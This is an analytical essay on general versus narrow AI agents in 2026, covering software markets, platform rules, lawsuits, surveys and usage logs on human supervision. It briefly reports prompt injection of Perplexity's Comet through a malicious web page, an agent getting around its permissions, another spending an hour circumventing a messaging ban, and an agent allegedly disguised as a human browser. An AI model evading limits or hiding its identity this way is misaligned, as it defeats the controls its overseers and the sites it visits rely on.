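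| Salesforce Agentforce | Agents inside Salesforce's customer-management software | Direct access to customer records |
| Microsoft's Copilot agents | Agents inside Microsoft 365 | Direct access to documents, email and calendars |
| Fin | A customer-service agent with its own specialised model | A company that works only on customer service |

Only Frontier is general in the sense that it works across most of a company's software, and even its customers may use it to run many narrow agents. The main difference in the table is who controls access to the data. Salesforce has to compete on quality if customers can move their records freely. But if it makes those records slow or expensive for outside agents to read, Agentforce could win without being a better agent.

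Established companies also have reason to worry about pricing, because many of them charge for each employee who uses their software. A business with 100 salespeople might pay Salesforce $100 a month for each, or $10,000 in total. If agents took over the routine updates and only 40 people still needed to log in, the bill would fall to $4,000, although Salesforce would store the same records as before. Salesforce could make up the difference by charging for each action an agent takes. Its revenue might then recover, but it would depend on how much agents do as well as how many employees use the software.

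OpenAI has described its plans differently to different audiences. Simo said that Frontier would work with established software vendors and give some of them a way into large companies. The Nightly's *The world-leading AI company just threatened one of Australia's great tech successes* relays a report by The Information that OpenAI executives told potential investors the company would replace software from Atlassian, Workday, Adobe, Slack and Salesforce. Both statements serve OpenAI's interests, because it needs those vendors' cooperation to connect Frontier to their products and needs investors to believe it can take a share of the vendors' revenue.

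Information Age quotes Atlassian's chief executive, Mike Cannon-Brookes, as seeing a "great partnership opportunity" with the AI developers. He argued that Atlassian's applications give agents the data and context they need, and a place to exchange information with people. This is plausible because an agent that manages a software project needs some record of who is doing what. But that record could be worth less to Atlassian if customers used it only through another company's agent.

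Established companies are also becoming less specialised. Efrati and Holmes report in The Information that Workday, which makes software for managing staff and finances, paid $1.1 billion for Sana. Sana's products search for information across a company's applications, and its agents update customer records and review legal contracts. The purchase put Workday in competition with Atlassian and the search company Glean, and a growing number of established firms now sell much the same AI products. A company that began with one narrow job can become more general without training a foundation model.

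### Why software shares fell

Shares in software companies dropped after OpenAI launched Presence. HubSpot fell by more than 12% and Atlassian by nearly 12%, according to 华尔街见闻's *下半年，垂直Agent先下牌桌？* ("Will specialised agents be the first to leave the table in the second half of the year?", 2026). Workday, Salesforce and Okta also fell. Okta manages logins and permissions, which Presence does not obviously replace, so investors seem to have sold software shares as a group.

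Webull's *Why Workday (WDAY) Shares Are Sliding Today* offers another explanation for the sector's weakness that month. IBM's warning about its results suggested that businesses were spending on AI hardware at the expense of other technology. A company that delays a Workday contract to buy memory chips has not replaced Workday with an agent. Workday's shares were already down 31% for the year. Webull runs a trading app and earns money when people trade, so it has an incentive to explain every price movement, but the hardware explanation is at least as plausible as the one about Presence.

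Several later share-price movements had equally mixed causes. Insider Monkey's *GPT-6 Astra Wiped 4%-5% Off Salesforce and ServiceNow in a Day* links one fall to fears that general agents would compete with specialist software. South (2026), in *Why Salesforce, ServiceNow and Snowflake All Dropped 4% Within Minutes*, describes another fall, which followed a single post by Meta, and notes that the worst-hit company arguably had the least to do with it. StockStory, which sells stock research, describes rises in *Salesforce, Workday, and PagerDuty Stocks Trade Up, What You Need To Know* (2026) and *HubSpot, ServiceNow, Okta, Workday, and Zscaler Shares Skyrocket* (2026).

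| Date in 2026 | Share movement | Reported reason |
|---|---|---|
| 13 July | ServiceNow rose 4.3% and Salesforce 2.4% | Investors moved money out of chip makers, and software companies were selling AI as a paid extra |
| Late July | HubSpot fell more than 12% and Atlassian nearly 12% | OpenAI launched Presence |
| 8 September | ServiceNow fell about 5% and Salesforce about 4% | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revived fears about general agents |
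| 14 September | Software shares rose broadly | Leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower AI development |
| 28 September | Salesforce, ServiceNow and Snowflake fell about 4% | Meta made an announcement |

The rise in software shares on 14 September supports the view that investors were worried about agents, because slower progress would give software companies more time to adapt. But investors were also moving money out of chip makers, as they had been in July, and that would have raised software shares whatever they thought about agents.

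Even a fall with only one cause would be hard to interpret. If investors think there is a probability q that a company will lose a fraction f of its value, its shares should fall by about q × f. A 12% fall could mean a 12% chance that the company becomes worthless, a 24% chance that it loses half its value, or a certain loss of 12%. In the first case, investors would think its product might disappear, while in the last they might only expect the product to survive with a lower profit margin.

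Share prices also reflect who investors expect to profit, not what kind of agent they expect to do the work. If every business replaced Salesforce's software with ten narrow agents from OpenAI, Salesforce's shares would collapse even though the market had become more specialised. Salesforce might instead prosper by selling one agent for everything. ServiceNow raised its target for AI contracts to $1.5 billion in 2026, which shows that an established company can find buyers for AI, but not whether those buyers want a general agent or a better version of the tool they already had.

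### Personal agents

Consumers have a simpler choice, and the largest launches aimed at them in 2026 were of general agents. OpenAI introduced its Dots in September for people on its more expensive plans. On 2 December it opened them to subscribers who pay $20 a month, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026).

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October 2026 that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for Muse, the company's rival agent, in about six weeks (CNA, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*, 2026). That is very fast growth, but Meta can advertise Muse to the huge audience of its own apps, and setting up an account takes less commitment than trusting an agent with a credit card. The number of users who still give Muse work after three months and the number who let it spend money would be better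 evidence of whether people want a general agent.

Meta then extended the same brand to businesses. Rike and Buchanan (2026), in *AI to ROI News & Analysis*, report that it announced Muse for Small Business in the week that South reported the fall in software shares. That week Microsoft also announced what Rike and Buchanan call a "SuperApp" for its business Copilot products and reduced its emphasis on consumers. Large companies are therefore trying to gather more tasks into one product for both consumers and businesses, although they disagree about which is the better market.

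OpenAI's flat price of $20 for many tasks is a bundle of the kind that Bakos and Brynjolfsson analysed, and the heaviest users may cost the company more than they pay. Keeping the same price and range of tasks for several years would suggest that the bundle covers its costs, whereas a low price during the first months of competing with Meta could simply be a way to win users.

Oversight is also different in this market, because most people have nobody to supervise an agent for them. An employer can assign someone to read logs and set permissions for 500 staff, but the owner of a dot has to decide alone whether to give it access to a bank account, and may approve the connection once and forget it. This favours products with strict default permissions, whatever their range of tasks. Buyers cannot judge those defaults from the price or the number of accounts.

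### Falling prices and open-weight models

Model makers have power over specialists who cannot get a comparable model elsewhere. Two trends are reducing that power, and the first is falling prices. Anthropic told investors that Claude Opus 5.5 had cut customers' cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In less than 18 months from January 2025, the cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents.

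Cheaper models do not necessarily mean smaller bills. An agent reads files, calls tools and checks its work, all of which uses tokens, the small units of text that models process and companies charge for. The 华尔街见闻 article, written by someone who works on AI applications, estimates that some long agent tasks use 100 or even 1,000 times as many tokens as a chat. If the price of a token fell 13-fold but an agent used 100 times as many tokens as a chat, the task would cost almost eight times as much. Specialists whose products do more for each customer may therefore worry just as much as before about what a model maker charges.

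The second trend is that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, match closed models after a short delay. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), calculated that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models in early December 2026. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

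Competition from open models limits what the maker of a closed model can charge. Suppose a specialist can run an open model for $1 per task, and its customers would pay $2 more for a closed model's better answers. The specialist will then pay the closed model's maker at most $3 per task. If the open model improves until customers would pay only 50 cents more for the closed model's answers, the limit falls to $1.50. The specialist might pay somewhat more for a time to avoid switching.

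Cursor's use of Kimi K2.5 shows that a large specialist will act on this. A law firm or bank might be more reluctant to use a Chinese model, and the American alternative is further behind. Running any model privately also takes engineers and hardware that a small company may not have. According to the 华尔街见闻 article, open models are also costly to develop, so some of their makers may start charging for access or stop releasing the weights. A specialist that uses a free model still depends on its supplier if it needs next year's version.

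The article forecasts that specialised agents with little more than packaging, instructions and a simple workflow will begin to leave the market, while industry knowledge will protect others. Its author's team compared models on a molecular-structure task with and without a "skill", a package of expert knowledge and procedures, and found that the skill still made a difference in some specialised cases. The article reports no scores, and its author works in the business of supplying AI applications. The forecast agrees with Laufer and colleagues' theory, in which companies that sell a model almost unmodified contribute the least. A wave of closures among such companies would be much better evidence for the theory than the forecast is.

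A model maker can put pressure on a specialist through access as well as price. In June 2025, amid reports that OpenAI was about to buy the coding company Windsurf, Anthropic cut off at short notice most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude models, which Windsurf's customers had been using every day. Rijo mentions two less dramatic risks from Anthropic's filing: the company may change usage limits, and it may retire models on which customers have built their workflows. When a model is retired, a specialist has to test its product again, even if the replacement is better and cheaper.

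Model makers also depend on their suppliers and customers. Nolan reports that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue passes through online marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of which compete with it, and that five customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. A specialist may therefore be able to buy Claude from a cloud company that has its own reasons to keep the customer. Losing one of those five customers would hurt Anthropic more than losing a small legal-software company, so the largest buyers can probably negotiate terms that a new specialist cannot.

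### WhatsApp's rule against general chatbots

A company that controls a popular platform can favour narrow assistants through its terms. In October 2025 Meta changed its terms for businesses that connect software to WhatsApp. From 15 January 2026, a company could not use the connection to offer a general AI assistant as its main service, but it could still use AI to serve its own customers. An airline could keep a flight-rebooking bot that ran on an OpenAI model, but OpenAI could no longer offer ChatGPT on WhatsApp.

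Meta said that it had designed the connection for businesses to talk to their customers, and that general chatbots were sending more messages than it had planned for. Those problems may have been real, but the rule also removed rival assistants from WhatsApp, which has billions of users, while Meta's own general assistant, Meta AI, remained available there.

In December 2025 Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the rule while it investigated, and the European Commission opened its own case. In February 2026 the Commission told Meta that it had provisionally found a likely breach of competition law and intended to order temporary access for rivals. Meta responded in March by offering to readmit general chatbots in Europe for 12 months, for a fee.

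Even when the rules admit everyone, charging by the message favours narrow assistants, which send fewer messages, and could still leave rivals at a disadvantage. At an illustrative fee of 5 cents for each message sent, a general assistant that sends a user 150 replies a month would owe Meta $7.50, more than a third of a $20 subscription. A shop's bot that sends four messages about a delivery would cost 20 cents.

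The dispute also makes growth figures a less reliable guide to what customers prefer. If service bots on WhatsApp grew faster than general assistants in 2026, part of the reason would be that Meta had excluded general assistants. Researchers could learn more by comparing countries where Meta's rule applied with countries where a regulator had suspended it.

Meta's rule separated bots by the service they offered rather than by what they could do with a customer's data, so it did not make the remaining bots safer to use. A shop's bot with access to payment details and no approval step could stay, while a general chatbot that could only answer questions had to leave. A rule aimed at safety would have been based first on the actions each bot could take.

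### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over an agent in Comet, Perplexity's web browser. The agent can search Amazon, compare products and place an order on a user's behalf through their logged-in account. Amazon brought the case under federal and Californian laws against unauthorised computer access. It alleged that Perplexity had disguised the agent's activity as that of a person using Google's Chrome browser, and had continued after Amazon told it to stop.

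Perplexity argued that an agent working on a customer's instructions has the same right to use the account as the customer. It also accused Amazon of wanting shoppers to see advertisements that an agent would ignore. Both companies have a commercial interest in the dispute. Amazon earns billions of dollars from advertising and offers its own AI shopping assistant. Perplexity's shopping agent would be much less attractive if it couldn't use the largest online shop in the United States.

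In a preliminary ruling in March 2026, a federal judge in San Francisco found that Amazon was likely to prove that Perplexity had entered customers' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's. She ordered Perplexity to keep its agent out of the password-protected parts of Amazon's site. Later that month, an appeals court put the order on hold while it considered the matter, which allowed the agent to continue. Neither ruling finally decided whether a customer's permission is enough.

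Whether an agent needs each website's consent matters more for general agents than for narrow assistants. A narrow assistant may need access to only two or three services, and its maker can negotiate with each. A general agent is useful because it can go wherever its user can. If every website's consent were necessary, OpenAI and Meta could probably reach agreements with the largest sites, but a start-up might not get a reply. The market could then have fewer general agents, each working well only on its partners' sites.

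Identification also helps shops oversee agents. If a shop can't tell an agent from a person, it can't reliably limit the agent's spending, ask the customer to confirm an unusual order or keep a separate record of what the agent did. But identification also lets the shop block a competitor's agent, so makers of independent agents have a reason to avoid it. They would have less reason if courts or regulators required shops to admit agents that identify themselves and follow the same security rules as the shops' own agents.

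## What product inventories and surveys of builders show

Two studies in 2025 examined how much freedom companies give their agents, which is hard to infer from sales and share prices. For the AI Agent Index, Staufer and colleagues catalogued what developers had published about 30 general-purpose products. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) asked engineers how they build and run agents, most of which do one bounded job. The Index lists many products that can work with little or no supervision, while most of the engineers described agents that stop for a person within ten steps. These results are compatible because the studies covered different kinds of agents.

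### How the Index chose its products

Staufer and colleagues started with 95 candidate agents and kept 30. To qualify, an agent had to break a broad goal into steps, make at least three tool calls on its own and be able to change things in other software. It also needed either a large audience or a prominent developer, such as one worth $1 billion or more. It had to handle general-purpose tasks without special setup, which ruled out agents built for a single field. Harvey and Cursor were candidates but are not on the final list. Claude Code was included because it can do many kinds of work by writing code.

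The Index deliberately left out narrow assistants, so it can't show whether general agents are displacing them. Not all of its 30 products are evidence of demand for general agents, either. Thirteen are enterprise platforms, such as Salesforce's Agentforce, on which businesses build their own agents, and those agents may be narrow. The rest are 12 chat applications with tools and 5 browser agents, a group that includes agents operating a phone or computer directly.

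Seven researchers filled in 45 fields for each product, or 1,350 in total. They used only public information, such as documentation, websites and demonstrations, and did not test how the agents behave. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but received substantive comments on only four products. The entries describe the market on 31 December 2025, before Cowork, OpenAI's dots and Meta's Muse existed.

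### Autonomy by type of product

The Index rates each product's autonomy on the L1 to L5 scale.

| Type of product | Number | Usual autonomy | Safety fields with no public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat applications with tools | 12 | L1 to L3 | 42 of 96 (44%) |
| Browser agents | 5 | L4 to L5 | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Enterprise platforms | 13 | L1 to L2 during design, often L3 to L5 once deployed | 69 of 104 (66%) |

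Enterprise agents become more autonomous after deployment because an event, such as a new email, can start them with no one present. Some chat products also exceed the usual range of autonomy. Ordinary chat is L1, but a "deep research" mode in the same application can reach L3 to L5. An employer that approves such a product for its staff therefore approves several levels of autonomy at once.

For the enterprise platforms, the researchers rated the most capable agent a customer could readily set up. An L5 rating means a business can run the agent unattended, but it does not measure how many businesses do.

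Approval requirements also vary by type of agent. Three programming agents ask for approval before sensitive operations such as editing files or running commands, while four browser agents ask only before high-risk steps such as logging in or paying. Twenty of the 30 products have a documented way to pause or stop the agent. Four that run autonomously, including HubSpot's Breeze and IBM's watsonx Orchestrate, do not. On some enterprise platforms, the only options are to stop every agent or withdraw the deployment. A company with 50 agents might hesitate to stop one that is misbehaving, because the other 49 would stop too.

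### Many products, few models

Nearly all 30 products rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini, and only Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and the Chinese developers run models of their own. Nine of the 13 enterprise platforms let customers choose between providers, which makes switching easier. Staufer and colleagues warn that a price rise, an outage or a new safety fault in one model family could affect many products at once. But they point out that evaluators can concentrate on a handful of models.

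More recent data suggests that businesses are adding AI providers. Datadog's *State of AI Engineering* analysed records from more than a thousand customers of its monitoring software in early 2026. OpenAI's share was 63%, down from 75% a year earlier, while Google's rose by 20 percentage points and Anthropic's by 23. The gains can exceed OpenAI's loss because one organisation can use several providers. The number of customers using OpenAI more than doubled over the same period.

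More than 70% of Datadog's customers used at least three models. All three could come from the same developer, so this offers less protection than it seems to. Providers' limits on requests caused almost a third of failed model calls in March 2026, or nearly 8.4 million failures. Narrow assistants are as exposed to this problem as general agents. Datadog's customers already pay to monitor their software, so they are not typical businesses, but LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering* also shows heavy reliance on a few developers. In that survey of 1,340 people in late 2025, more than two-thirds said their organisations used GPT models.

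### Missing safety information

Eight of the Index's fields concern safety, which makes 240 entries across the 30 products. The researchers found no public information for 135 of those entries. Claude Code had public information for all eight fields, while the agents from Manus and Moonshot AI had it for only one field each.

The total probably overstates a little how many safety documents are missing, because the eight fields include capability benchmarks and known incidents. A product may have no incident entry because nobody has reported one. The narrower counts are more worrying: 25 products disclosed no internal safety results, and 23 had no information about outside testing.

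A company with an empty entry may have tested its agent and kept the results private, or may never have tested it. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, a press statement about the Index, accuses developers of "withholding" evidence, which assumes that the evidence exists. Buyers are equally uninformed in both cases, but the remedies differ. A disclosure rule would make companies publish existing results, but a company that had never tested its agent would also have to be required to test it.

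Developers often publish a system card, a document that describes a system's risks and the tests it went through. Most cards cover a model rather than an agent built on it. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, 13 of the products had frontier levels of autonomy, and developers disclosed safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four of those: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

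The count of four agents with dedicated system cards may be too high. The Index's entry for Claude Code cites the system card for a model, Opus 4.5, though that card does have a section on the misuse of agents. In their case study of ChatGPT Agent, Staufer and colleagues count only that product and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use as having dedicated cards. The distinction matters because testing the model alone leaves out the agent's tools and permissions.

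### Who controls each part, and who can see it

Staufer and colleagues examined three products in detail, one of each type.

| Product | Who supplies the parts | When a person must approve | What is hard to see or control |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent | OpenAI supplies the model, the scaffold and a virtual computer | Before sensitive steps such as a checkout | OpenAI has little control over outside websites and tools |
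| Perplexity Comet | Perplexity supplies the browser and scaffold | Comet proceeds by itself once the user has made a request | Websites have no agreed way to set terms for the agent |
| HubSpot Breeze | OpenAI supplies the model, HubSpot the templates and tools, and the customer the final design | By default, but automatically triggered agents can run without approval | HubSpot sees only part of how customers use it, and customers can't inspect the model |

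OpenAI can coordinate safety measures across ChatGPT Agent because it controls both the model and the scaffold. The agent was the only product in the Index to cryptographically sign its web requests, which lets websites verify where they came from. But the same chat box handles both simple questions (L1) and actions on websites (L4), so users may not realise which requests will have real consequences.

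Users can't easily redirect Comet until it has finished. In 2025, security researchers showed that a malicious web page could give it commands. Perplexity has published research on preventing such attacks, but Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation of Comet itself and no outside testing. The websites Comet visits may have no relationship with Perplexity, which is partly why Amazon went to court.

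Breeze mostly works with a company's own records and tools, which limits the harm it can do to outsiders. HubSpot hired a security firm to try to break into Breeze, but published neither the method nor the results. The customer sets the tool permissions and decides which actions need approval.

This division of labour can make a simple fault hard to find. Suppose a Breeze agent begins replacing correct phone numbers with wrong ones after OpenAI updates its model. OpenAI knows the model changed but has no reason to look at the phone numbers. HubSpot might notice more edits than usual without knowing they are wrong. The customer could recognise the errors but may have nobody checking. Even if it finds them, it can't tell whether the model, the template or its own instructions caused them.

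*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) proposes a way to divide these duties. Developers should build the controls that let people monitor and pause an agent. The businesses that deploy it should decide how closely to supervise each action, based on its risk and whether they can undo it. When several agents or organisations are involved, whoever runs the software that coordinates them should oversee the whole chain. For Breeze, HubSpot would have to provide a reliable way to stop a single agent, and the customer would decide whether changing a phone number needs approval.

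Under the proposal, developers would also relax approval requirements only when an agent's record justifies it. This is harder for HubSpot than for OpenAI because customers hold much of the evidence about whether a Breeze agent did its job well. HubSpot and each customer would have to agree on what to share, and many customers would not want to show a supplier their mistakes.

### What builders described

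Pan and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 people between April and November 2025. Their main results cover the 86 surveyed systems that were in production or in a pilot with users. Every survey question was optional, so several of the best-known figures come from far fewer than 86 answers.

| Finding | Share | Based on |
|---|---|---|
| The agent takes at most 10 steps before a person intervenes | 68% | 60 survey answers |
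| People check the agent's output as part of evaluation | 74% | 31 survey answers |
| The team uses off-the-shelf models without retraining them | 70% | 20 case studies |
| The team uses closed models | 85% | 20 case studies |
| The agent follows a structured workflow | 80% | 20 case studies |

Even a random sample would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way with 60 answers, and about 15 with 31. This sample was not random, because the researchers recruited people through their own professional networks, events and courses, with several of the events and courses connected to Berkeley. Most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas.

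The 74% figure shows how many teams use human evaluation at all. Pan and colleagues write that teams "depend primarily on human evaluation", but respondents could select several methods, and 52% said they used an AI model as a judge. LangChain's larger survey had similar results, with 59.8% reporting human review and 53.3% an AI judge.

One agent in the case studies prepares insurance approvals for medical treatment. It always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. It can decide how to complete each stage but can't change the order or set a new goal. Only one of the 20 teams let an agent explore freely, and that agent ran inside an isolated environment with strict automatic checks on the code it produced.

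### Why they gave up capability for control

The teams' main difficulty was reliability, and many had no quick way to tell whether an agent was right. Programmers can compile and test code, but the insurance team may learn of a mistake only when it loses money or a patient's approval comes late. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no standard set of test questions with known answers, so they relied on user feedback, trials of alternative versions and expert review. Experts have less to check when an agent follows a short, fixed sequence of steps.

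Restrictions also make the remaining errors less harmful. An agent that diagnoses faults in live computer systems can write a report and suggest a repair, but an engineer has to make the repair. Other teams let agents make changes only in a copy of the real system. About half of the surveyed agents served the company's own employees, who could catch errors before they reached customers. Controls could still fail. One team gave its agent the same permissions as its user, but found that the agent could get around those permissions when a tool and a document had conflicting rules.

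Agents could often pause for a person without causing an unacceptable delay. Two-thirds of the surveyed systems could take minutes or longer to respond, and interviewees said an agent that took several minutes was still about ten times faster than a person doing the job. Gwern's argument that human checks slow agents down is therefore weaker for these systems. It applies better to the five case studies that needed instant responses, including voice agents that must keep up with a conversation.

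Teams avoided retraining models because it takes data and effort, and they may have to repeat it whenever the underlying model changes. Written instructions are easier to revise, but they can also stop working after an upgrade, so one team kept an old model running alongside the new one. Most teams chose closed models because the best ones cost little compared with the experts whose time they saved. The three teams that used open models had very large workloads or rules against sending data outside the company.

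These reasons are plausible, but the study can't show that tight control makes a deployment succeed, because it did not compare these systems with similar projects that failed. Pan and colleagues did find that research prototypes took more steps than deployed agents. This may be because teams reduce an agent's autonomy before they release it, or because the most autonomous prototypes never reach users.

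### Comparing the two studies

The same agent could fit both sets of results. An insurer might build a claims agent on one of the Index's enterprise platforms and make it stop for approval after every five steps. Staufer and colleagues would rate the platform as high as L5, because a customer could run an agent on it unattended, while Pan and colleagues would record the five steps this agent takes before each approval.

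The number of steps an agent takes and its autonomy level also measure different things. An agent that sorts each incoming email in two steps without consulting anyone is at L5, while one that takes 40 steps to research a report with its user guiding it throughout is at a lower level.

The two studies show that developers were selling highly autonomous general products in 2025, while dozens of teams chose to run agents under much tighter control. They don't show which approach was more common across the economy, because neither drew a random sample of businesses. They also don't show that being general makes an agent more autonomous, since Fin is narrow and runs unattended, while the general chat products in the Index mostly wait for user input. A fairer test would record how often people intervene when general and narrow agents do the same task at the same company.

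### Evidence from 2026

Later interviews suggest that human review remains common in production. For *Agentic AI in Industry*, Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026) interviewed 16 people at 12 companies about agents in software engineering. Seven companies used AI only as an assistant, four gave agents bounded tasks such as reviewing code, and one had several agents working together under human direction. Engineers at four companies had built more advanced experimental systems that were not in normal use. One of these systems could assess safety risks, but the company could not document the limits of the system's behaviour, which was a requirement for safety-related work.

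Human review was also becoming a bottleneck, because agents produced more work than people could check. Two interviewees said that for complex or niche tasks it was faster to write code from scratch than to check and debug what the AI had written.

Large companies outside the technology sector have made similar choices. *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments* (Lorica, 2026) describes how DBS Bank uses chains of 70 to 80 specialised agents to help prepare credit memos, with people responsible for the final analysis. An inventory might count that system as one product or as dozens. Lorica cautions that most published results of this kind come from vendors or the companies themselves.

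Better models may remove some of the reasons for tight workflows. Lyu, Williams and colleagues (*How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, 2026) interviewed 20 builders of software-engineering agents between February and May 2026 and then surveyed 80 more. Like the teams in Pan and colleagues' study, these builders tried written instructions before retraining a model. But some found that rules they had written to compensate for a weak model held back a stronger one. A model update could also change an agent's behaviour even when the team had changed nothing.

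Of the 80 builders surveyed, 55% had worked on agents for a specific engineering task and 36% on general-purpose agents. These figures do not measure market share, because everyone surveyed worked on software-engineering agents and 55 of the 80 came from a paid research platform. In interviews, some teams said they avoided restrictions that might reduce performance, and one interviewee described an agent that spent nearly an hour finding a way around a ban on broadcasting messages. About 81% of those surveyed thought it effective to enforce the most important limits outside the model's instructions, for example by restricting access or requiring a person's authorisation.

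Broader surveys conflict on how much autonomy companies give AI agents. *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key* (Salivio, 2026) reports on Stack Overflow research with 1,100 technology workers, which found that most organisations still limited agents' autonomy. In *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026), over half of 3,600 decision-makers said their AI could act on its own, and 87% saw a gap in approval and control. Both findings could be true if companies let agents act alone only on certain tasks.

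Opinions may also be less stable than a single survey suggests. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that 56% of companies with autonomous agents in August 2026 either let them change live systems after automatic checks alone or planned to within a year, down from 75% in July. Such a large fall in one month may be due more to a difference in who answered than to a change in policy, and the figures combine companies that already allow this with those that only plan to.

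Even within one profession, people supervise agents in very different ways. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, 52.3% of survey respondents said they checked the result after the agent had finished, 40.2% let it run with little monitoring, and 30.8% reviewed changes step by step. Some evidently use more than one approach, since these figures add up to more than 100%. When the work was important or risky, 70.1% said they paid closer attention. A quarter said their attention was limited or had declined over time, and the true share could be higher because people may not notice that they have started checking less.

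## What usage logs and tests show about supervision

Usage logs record approvals and interruptions as they happen, while surveys depend on what people remember. The most detailed published logs come from Claude Code, which Anthropic sells as a programming agent. Willison (2026), in *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic’s general agent*, calls it a "general agent" disguised as a developer tool. Its logs are therefore useful evidence about general agents, although most of the work in them is programming.

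### How people supervise Claude Code

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses two sets of records from late 2025 and early 2026. The first set comes from Claude Code, where the researchers could follow a session from the first request to the result. The second comes from Anthropic's public API, through which other companies' software uses Claude. Thousands of customers use the API, but Anthropic can't reliably link an agent's separate requests, so the researchers examined 998,481 individual tool calls, each a single action such as reading a file or sending a message.

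Privacy rules prevented the researchers from reading the records, so they had Claude judge how complex each task was, how risky each action was and whether a person was involved. They checked its judgements against internal data where they could.

At the time, Claude Code asked for permission before each action unless the user changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is the work the agent does between a user's message and its next stop.)

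Anthropic concludes that people change how they supervise agents as they gain experience. New users approve each step, so they have little reason to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work, watch it and step in when something goes wrong.

Another possible explanation is that experienced users give the agent harder tasks, which need more correction. The figures also cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have wanted to give the agent more autonomy from the start. Tracking the same people over time would show how much each one changed.

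Many interruptions also had little to do with safety. The most common reasons, as classified by Claude, were:

| Why Claude Code stopped itself | Why people interrupted it |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches (35%) | To add technical context or correct it (32%) |
| To collect diagnostic information or test results (21%) | It was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%) |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request (13%) | They had enough help to continue alone (7%) |
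| To ask for missing passwords or access (12%) | They wanted to take the next step themselves (7%) |
| To get approval before acting (11%) | To change the requirements (5%) |

On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. Anthropic considers these questions a form of oversight. They help only when the agent detects its own uncertainty, so a person would still need to notice the mistakes it makes confidently.

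Most turns are short enough for a person to follow, with a median of about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then declined somewhat as many new users joined. Few people are likely to watch a screen attentively for 45 minutes, so supervision of those turns probably depends on checking the result.

### Supervision of other companies' agents

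On the public API, 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% for complex ones. People were therefore less involved in the tasks where an early mistake could affect more later steps. Possible reasons are that approving every step is harder when there are more steps, and that experienced users, who tend to allow more autonomy, may attempt more complex work.

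Anthropic found that 73% of tool calls appeared to have a person in the loop, 80% appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. The 73% is probably too high because Claude, which classified the calls, sometimes counted people who weren't supervising, such as the writer of a message the agent was moderating. When Claude classified a call as involving nobody, it was nearly always right. The figure may also miss some supervision, because a customer's staff could review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it.

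The 0.8% figure, about 8,000 actions in the sample, can understate the risk because it counts actions rather than tasks. If an agent reads 99 files and then emails a customer, only 1% of its actions are irreversible, but the task still includes a step that can't be undone. Software engineering also accounted for nearly half of the tool calls, and programmers can usually restore an earlier version of a file. The share of irreversible actions is probably higher among agents that write to customers or move money.

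Anthropic did not sort the API's agents into general and narrow, so the figures can't show which kind people watch more closely. It recommends that regulators ask whether people can monitor an agent and intervene, rather than require a person to approve every action. The company benefits commercially from agents that need fewer approvals. Its logs are good evidence that many users prefer watching to approving, but they don't show that watching catches as many serious errors.

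### Supervisors who know the subject

A follow-up, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), covered about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the work. The agent took about ten actions per user message.

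Claude also rated how well each user seemed to understand the task. An accountant who had never programmed could count as an expert if they knew exactly which rules a script for reconciling accounts had to follow. Novices' messages led to about five actions each and experts' to about 12. Sessions with a novice ended in verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. (Success counted as verified if there was firm evidence, such as passing tests or the user's explicit confirmation.)

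The measures overlap somewhat, since a user who gives precise feedback will look more expert and is also more likely to confirm that the work succeeded. If the result holds, narrow assistants have an advantage in supervision. A lawyer who uses a legal assistant is checking work in a familiar field, while someone who uses one general agent for taxes, contracts and medical forms is likely to be a novice in at least one. But moderate knowledge provided most of the benefit, so the supervisor of a general agent may not need to be an expert in everything it does.

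The study left out sessions that ran without a user present, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity. Supervision depends more on permissions and later checks when no user is present.

### Why frequent approval requests lose their value

According to Anthropic, by August 2026 Claude Code users were approving 97% of requests for individual actions and rejecting 39% of the whole plans Claude presented. Some of those rejections were probably about preferences rather than safety, but they show that people read plans more critically than single commands.

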